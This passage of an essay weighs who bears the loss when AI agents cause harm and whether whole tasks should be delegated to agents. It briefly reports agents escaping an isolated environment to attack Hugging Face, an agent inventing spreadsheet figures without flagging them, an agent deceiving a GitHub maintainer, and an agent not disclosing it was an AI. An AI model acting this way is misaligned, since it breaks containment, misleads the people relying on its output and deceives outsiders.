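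The bill wasn't law by November 9, when Dickinson Wright described what would happen "if it passes". If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto.

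Other bills would make private claims easier. The AI LEAD Act, by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would create a federal product-liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### Three ways to assign the loss

One proposal is to attribute an agent's actions to the people and companies behind it without making the agent a legal person. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that argues that autonomy alone shouldn't create a responsibility gap. This seems right, and it avoids the main problem with legal personhood, which is that an agent without money can't compensate anyone. But it doesn't settle how to divide the loss among those people and companies. If courts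 always held the deployer liable because it is closest to the harm, developers would have less reason to fix faults that only they can fix.

Another approach to liability is to treat agents like animals. Under traditional common law, a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does even if he was careful, while a dog's keeper is strictly liable only if he knew or should have known that it was dangerous. Similarly, the law could impose strict liability for agents that can break into computers and require reasonable care with those that can only look up orders. The main objection is that a keeper can learn a dog's habits and the breeder can't change them overnight, but a developer can replace a model overnight, even if a shop has used it safely for six months.

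Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay victims. Keith reports that the October panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents. Nuclear operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, they all contribute to a shared fund, up to a limit. Insurers might also demand safeguards before agreeing to cover an agent.

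Agents' errors are difficult to insure because they can happen together. Suppose 10,000 shops use agents, and each shop has a 1% chance of a serious loss every year. If the losses are independent, insurers can expect about 100 claims a year, and almost always between 70 and 130. If all the shops use the same model and fail only when it gets a bad update, insurers will receive no claims in most years and 10,000 claims about once a century. Both cases average 100 claims a year, but the second could bankrupt an insurer that had set its prices for the first.

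### Contracts and insurance policies that leave deployers with the loss

Until lawmakers act, companies are using contracts to divide much of the risk. Kim (2026) expects terms of service, which technology companies draft on their own, to be the most common form of AI regulation in the near future. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* reviewed several agent platforms' contracts and found mostly standard disclaimers and few terms about risks particular to agents.

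These terms divide the loss only between the companies that agreed to them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, notes that the terms don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. An injured outsider can therefore still sue the provider. But if the outsider sues the shop and wins, the shop may not be able to recover anything from the provider. A large company might negotiate better terms with the provider, but a small shop probably can't.

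A deployer's insurance may not cover an agent's error. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. A separate cyber policy might still cover a data leak, so a deployer needs to check both policies before letting an agent run unattended.

Some agent providers may take on more responsibility to attract customers. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a provider could gain customers' trust by accepting some of a legal agent's duties or having a third party accept them, as some payment companies already accept part of the liability for a sale.

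### One claim: a leaked address

Suppose a man orders a present from the shop for his partner. She leaves him and moves without telling him where. The courier redirects the parcel and records her new address in the shop's system. When the man asks the agent what happened to the parcel, he passes the identity check because the order is his, and the agent gives him her address. He turns up at her door, and she spends $4,000 on moving again.

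She has no contract with the shop, because he placed the order. A computer-misuse claim would probably fail too, since the agent used only records the shop had allowed it to open. If the agent had found the address by logging in to the courier's system with somebody else's password, the courier might have a claim, but would still have to address the question of intent.

Negligence is a more promising claim. She could argue that a shop that stores people's addresses owes those people a duty to keep the addresses private, and that a simple rule in the scaffold could have hidden redirected addresses from senders. The shop needn't have foreseen this man's visit, because misuse of a private address is foreseeable. The shop could reply that he might have found her another way, or that the cost of moving is a purely financial loss. In California, it couldn't argue that the agent had acted on its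 own.

In the EU, she would probably do better under data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of its rules, and the organisation in charge of the data escapes liability only by proving that it wasn't responsible in any way. The new product rules would help her only if she suffered a medically recognised psychological injury or another harm they cover.

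Her claim against the model's developer is weaker, because the shop decided what the agent could see. It would be stronger if the developer had known that its model often revealed private details despite instructions not to, and hadn't warned businesses. If she won against the shop alone, terms like the "solely responsible" clause could stop the shop from recovering the $4,000 from the developer.

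A lawyer could easily cost her more than $4,000. A small-claims court may be more realistic, as it was for Moffatt, who had no lawyer. But Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while the woman would have to get the record of the conversation from the shop or from the man she moved to avoid.

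## The arguments for and against delegating whole tasks

Liability rules determine who pays after an agent causes a loss, but they don't settle whether anyone should give an agent a whole task. Some researchers argue that the most autonomous agents shouldn't exist.

### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue, in effect, as follows:

1. The more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
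2. People who use a fully autonomous agent cede all control.
3. The benefits of agents don't require this.
4. So nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

They don't object to semi-autonomous agents, which they think offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

To support the first premise, they collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that more autonomy adds risk for nine of the values and can add both risks and benefits for the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability). Safety worries them most, because an agent that writes its own code might get around a guardrail that protects lives. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber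 crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

This method can show that a risk is plausible, but not how quickly it grows. The false alarm is a good reason to require a human decision before launching a missile, but it's weak evidence that refunds need one, because the stakes are far lower.

The first premise is probably true if everything else stays the same, but it doesn't hold when comparing different agents, because risk also depends on what an agent can reach and how much harm a mistake could do. A model that only sorts emergency calls into queues is at the second-lowest level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, yet one wrong choice could kill someone. A model that writes and runs code in a sealed test environment is at the top level and can do almost no harm. Autonomy is a separate design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue,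 so a developer can give an agent more autonomy and compensate by reducing its permissions.

But this reply also supports Mitchell and colleagues' argument. If developers choose how much autonomy to give an agent, they can't defend a fully autonomous one as the inevitable result of better models.

### What counts as full autonomy

The second premise depends on a shifting definition of full autonomy. The top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale includes any agent that writes and runs new code, such as Claude Code, but their introduction includes only agents that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defends a similar conclusion but uses the term for an AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight.

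The second premise is false under the broad definition, because a programmer who approves every command has ceded very little control to Claude Code. The two narrower definitions make the premise close to true, but then the conclusion applies to few of the agents that companies want to use. The shop could accept the conclusion and still let its agent pay refunds unattended, because the shop's own programmers wrote all the agent's tools.

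Agents can end up with more autonomy than their developers intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they wrote code to escape it. I think the best version of the argument against full autonomy is that an agent that can write any code is limited only by the barriers around it, and nobody knows all the flaws in those barriers.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies to Mitchell and colleagues that it defends only agents that have verified credentials, stay within the scope their users delegate, and owe those users a duty of loyalty. It grants that serious dangers remain but argues that the question is now whether platforms may shut agents out, not whether to build them. The conditions it sets for agents are sensible. But Mitchell and colleagues doubt that agents will stay within their scope, so the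 reply assumes much of what it needs to prove.

### Whether the benefits need it

Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although they also say that agents become more helpful with each level of autonomy because users have less to do. They consider the view that a fully autonomous general intelligence could help with problems like climate change and hunger, and answer that if anyone builds such a system, people should keep some control over it too.

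Research on mixed teams supports the third premise. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work* (2025) compared human workers with agents on the same computer tasks. One agent failed some data-analysis tasks because it couldn't find the files. When a person gathered the files first, the agent produced a correct result and finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

The study also found that people who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while people who gave it whole tasks worked 17.7% slower because they had to check and repair the results. However, those who delegated whole tasks did only about 6% of the human work in the study, and they may have been less skilled to begin with.

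*Tendem* (2026), which appears to be a platform's test of its own service, found that AI and human workers together were faster, cheaper and better than freelancers alone. AI alone was quick and cheap on some tasks, but much of its output didn't meet the requirements.

The third premise seems right about a lot of current work. It is weaker where people's time is the scarce resource. That seems to be the case in software, where the number of releases has grown much less than the amount of code. If the benefit of an agent is that nobody has to be there, keeping a person involved gives up at least part of that benefit.

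### The case for delegation

Advocates can point to useful work that people don't get around to. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question, often take more than a year. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a system that selects studies, extracts their data and judges how biased they might be. Its developers used it to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, by going through 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

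The alternative to an AI-updated review may be an out-of-date one, so it seems unfair to compare the AI only with an ideal human team. But two people checked the results behind these new conclusions, so the example supports delegating most of the work more than letting the AI work unattended, especially since doctors might act on a wrong conclusion.

Agents are also much faster and cheaper. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work*, agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two agents built on open-source software cost $0.94 and $2.39. But agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some of their failures were hard to spot. When one agent couldn't read scanned bills, it put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without flagging them.

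*FrontierFinance* (2026) found a similar trade-off in financial modelling. Experts took an average of 18.3 hours per task, while GPT-5.4 took 0.97 and Opus 4.6 took 0.71. Graders judged that one of the experts' financial models needed rebuilding from scratch, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. Delegating a task saves about 17 hours, but that saving is lost if someone must then spend 18 hours rebuilding the model. Delegation is still worthwhile if this happens rarely and someone notices when it does.

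Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, nearly five hours, is far longer than almost any Claude Code turn. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, and the real gap may be much smaller, because a time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not the agent.

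Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, who got better results while intervening less. This suggests that some users could safely interrupt less often, though it doesn't show that they could stop checking the results.

### Comparing agents' mistakes with people's

The advocates' most important point is that people make mistakes too. If an agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and clerks get 8% wrong, a shop that rejects the agent because of its errors will have more errors. I think this is the right comparison, but the results vary a lot between tasks.

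In its developers' own tests, reported in a preprint, otto-SR did better than graduate-level researchers on medical reviews. It identified 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for the researchers, and extracted data more accurately (93.1% against 79.7%). It was about as good as they were at rejecting ineligible studies (97.9% against 98.1%).

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on a harder task. In a 2016 competition, statisticians wrote programs to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets they couldn't see. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answers. Perrett and colleagues gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions twenty times and compared its programs with the human entries, including nine from teams with PhD-level expertise.

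Three of the 20 programs didn't run. Five others failed catastrophically, two of them with typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations (an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large). Eight programs were about as accurate as the middling human entries, and none matched the best ones. The experts had used a wide range of methods but got fairly similar results.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI. The human teams had chosen to compete and presumably tested their programs before submitting them. An agent that could run its own code and read the error messages would probably have fixed the three programs that crashed. All eight good programs used an existing software package, while in the worst ones the AI tried to write a statistical method from scratch. A company could require the agent to use the package. Perrett and colleagues rightly object that such an instruction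 takes human expertise, but the company would need the expert once rather than for every task.

The largest errors are also the easiest to catch, because a few lines of code could reject an effect of a billion standard deviations. A less obvious fault in the eight good programs worries me more. Each estimate came with a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but these ranges missed it noticeably more often than those in most of the expert entries. Someone who saw a sensible estimate would have little reason to doubt its range. Average error rates alone therefore don't show how many of the errors someone would notice, which matters most when programs run unattended.

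*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a third comparison, from an experiment with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

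Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% got an offer, against 8.70% of those interviewed by people, although the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report no decline in the new staff's productivity. They attribute the results to the AI covering the required topics more consistently than a large group of recruiters did.

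*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

The interviewing agent, which followed a fixed guide, was more consistent than people, while Codex, which had to choose its own statistical method, was far less consistent. Three studies aren't enough to establish a rule, but they suggest that agents will compare better with a company's staff on tasks where the steps are already clear.

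### When it pays to check

A company can keep most of an agent's speed and still have a person check each result before it takes effect. Whether this is worth the money depends on four numbers: the probability that the agent succeeds (p), the loss from a failure nobody detects (L), the share of failures the reviewer catches (d), and the cost of a review (c). Review pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

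Suppose an accounting firm has an agent prepare and file tax returns for small businesses. A wrong return costs $2,000 in penalties and corrections, a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each review costs $20.

| Agent's success rate | Loss that review prevents, per return | Gain or loss after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $160 | $140 gain |
| 95% | $80 | $60 gain |
| 98.75% | $20 | None |
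| 99.9% | $1.60 | $18.40 loss |

At 95%, the firm should clearly check every return. At 99.9%, it would spend $20 to save $1.60.

The same numbers can show whether to use the agent at all. Suppose an accountant charges $100 per return and gets 98% of them right, and the average loss from errors brings the total cost to $140. An agent that charges $5 and gets 95% right costs $105 without review, so it is cheaper overall even though it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. With review, it costs $45, ignoring the cost of fixing the errors the reviewer finds. If the agent got only 90% right, it would cost $205 without review and $65 with it. The advocates are right about delegation in this example, but the cheapest option at both success rates includes a human reviewer.

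The cost of review may also be higher for an agent's work than for a person's. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as the ones they had conducted themselves. Their familiarity with their own interviews probably explains much of the difference. A company that estimates c from how long its staff take to check their own work will probably set it too low.

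### Where the rule breaks down

The formula requires the agent's success rate, which the firm usually doesn't know and can't learn from a test on other people's tasks or from a few weeks of good results. To be 95% confident that the rate is above the 98.75% threshold, the firm would need about 240 correct returns in a row, on cases like the ones the agent will handle.

The formula also treats each failure as a separate event, although copies of one model may all fail together. Suppose a larger firm files 10,000 returns a day. On 999 days out of 1,000 they are all correct, but on the remaining day a bad update makes every one of them wrong and costs $20 million. The firm should check five of each day's returns before filing any, even though the average success rate of 99.9% is too high for review to be worthwhile under the formula. These checks would cost $100 a day and reveal the bad update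 99.97% of the time, preventing an average loss of almost $20,000 a day. Checking all 10,000 would cost $200,000 a day and prevent little further loss.

An agent can also do irreversible harm, which reviewing its finished work can't undo. Suppose that once in 100,000 returns the agent deletes all the firm's client records, at a cost of $5 million. That adds an average of $50 per return, compared with $2 from ordinary errors at a 99.9% success rate. The records would be gone before anyone reviewed the return, so the firm would have to take away the agent's permission to delete them or keep a backup the agent can't reach.

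An average is also a poor way to judge a loss that might put the firm out of business, since the firm may no longer exist to collect the savings on later returns. And if the harm is someone's death, many people would say that no amount of money saved on other tasks could make up for it.

Finally, a company will usually count only its own losses. If clients pay $1,900 of the $2,000 for each wrong return, the firm loses $100. At a 95% success rate, review then saves the firm an average of $4 per return and costs it $20, so the firm will stop checking, even though review would save it and its clients a combined $80. Liability can correct this by making the firm pay for the whole loss, but it works badly when the victims don't know an agent harmed them or can't afford to sue.

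### Consent and disclosure

Some objections would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake. One is that people shouldn't have to deal with a machine without knowing it or agreeing to it. The agent that ran Andon Market, for example, didn't always tell job candidates that it was an AI.

The best reply is that companies can tell people they are dealing with an AI and let them choose, and that most people may not mind. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the AI identified itself at the start of the interview, and 78% of applicants who were given a choice picked it. Applicants interviewed by the AI were about as likely to recommend the company as those interviewed by a human, and fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.30% compared with 5.98%).

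This reply seems good for disclosure. Telling people is easy, and a company that expects them to object has more reason to tell them. Consent is harder, because five percent of applicants ended the interview rather than talk to an AI, and most others' willingness doesn't mean those applicants agreed. If someone has to accept the AI or give up the job, their acceptance means little. Jabarian and Henkel's choice condition avoids this by offering a human interviewer, but it requires the company to keep enough recruiters.

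An agent can affect people who never deal with it. The woman whose new address the shop's agent revealed couldn't have consented, because she wasn't the customer, but she wouldn't have consented to a clerk handling her address either. We expect a company to take care not to harm the people its work affects, but we don't usually ask them all to approve its methods. I think the same should apply to agents, so the lack of consent from outsiders is a reason to limit what an agent can reach rather than never to use one. This argument doesn't cover experiments, where outsiders bear a risk that the company took to learn something, so the GitHub maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had a stronger complaint than an ordinary customer would.

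### Decisions that people may be owed

Perhaps a person should make certain decisions even if an agent would make them just as well. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses choices between values that can't be measured on one scale, and suggests that we may want to reserve some of these trade-offs for people. In a custody case, for example, the parents may reasonably want not only a correct decision but also a judge who can understand what it means to them and who will have to answer for it.

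An advocate of delegation could reply that having a human decide is often worse than it sounds. A clerk with nine seconds per case has no time to consider what anyone has to say, whereas an agent can spend an hour on a case at any time of day. The advocate could also suggest letting the agent decide and giving everyone the right to appeal to a person.

For refunds, an appeal is probably enough, as long as the person who hears it has time to consider the case and the power to change the result. Appeals work less well when a decision does immediate harm, such as cutting off someone's benefits, or when people can't tell that they have grounds for one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service. The overall results looked equal between groups but hid differences by age, by salary and among people who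 belonged to more than one group. Applicants could not have discovered these differences from their own rejections.

Another option is to divide the task, as in Jabarian and Henkel's study, where an AI agent interviewed the applicants and a human recruiter made the decision. But when the AI had conducted the interview, recruiters gave less weight to interview scores and more to a language test, so what applicants said in the interview counted for less. Having a person make the final choice isn't enough if the point of a hearing is to have someone take your side of the story seriously.

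### Skills that fade

People who delegate whole tasks get less practice at them. Feng and colleagues recommend low levels of agent autonomy when the user is trying to learn. For example, they say a language student shouldn't let an agent write a full translation. They also suggest agents designed to leave some of the work to the user.

One reply to the concern that people lose the skills they delegate is that the loss isn't always bad. Few people can still shoe a horse, and hardly anyone suffers for it. A company that delegates its tax returns to an agent could keep a few experts for emergencies and let everyone else lose the skill.

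This argument is convincing when the machine no longer needs people. Until then, reviewers catch fewer errors as their skills fade. Suppose the accounting firm's agent gets 98% of returns right. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, each $20 review saves $32 on average. If they get out of practice and catch only 40%, it saves $16, which is less than the review costs. The firm then has a financial reason to stop reviewing, which would give its staff even less practice. I don't know of any firm where this has happened, but Bainbridge's warnings about factory operators make it plausible. The firm could have its reviewers prepare some returns themselves, but it would have to count the extra expense as part of the cost of using the agent.

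### Lost jobs

More reliable agents would strengthen the objection about jobs, because companies could replace more people with them. Mitchell and colleagues worry that this would widen the gap between the people who create AI and the people whose data trained it, often without their consent.

The usual reply to concerns about job losses is that labour-saving machines have put people out of work before, and most people are better off for having them. Banning an agent to protect a job would also be wasteful. If a person charges $24.79 for a task that an agent could do equally well for $2.39, the ban costs $22.40 per task. Society could instead let the agent do the task and use that money to support or retrain the worker.

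But nobody has to pay the worker the $22.40. Without a tax or some other arrangement, it goes to the company or its customers. The company's saving is partly a transfer from someone who used to earn a living from the work, and society gains from it only to the extent that the worker finds something else useful to do.

Still, I don't think this makes it wrong for one small shop to use a refund agent. If it kept its clerks while its competitors cut their costs, it might have to close, and the clerks would lose their jobs anyway. Governments are in a better position to help because they can tax the gains from all the companies at once. But the shop owes its clerks something, such as honest notice and a chance to move to other work, particularly if it used their past decisions to test the agent that replaces them.
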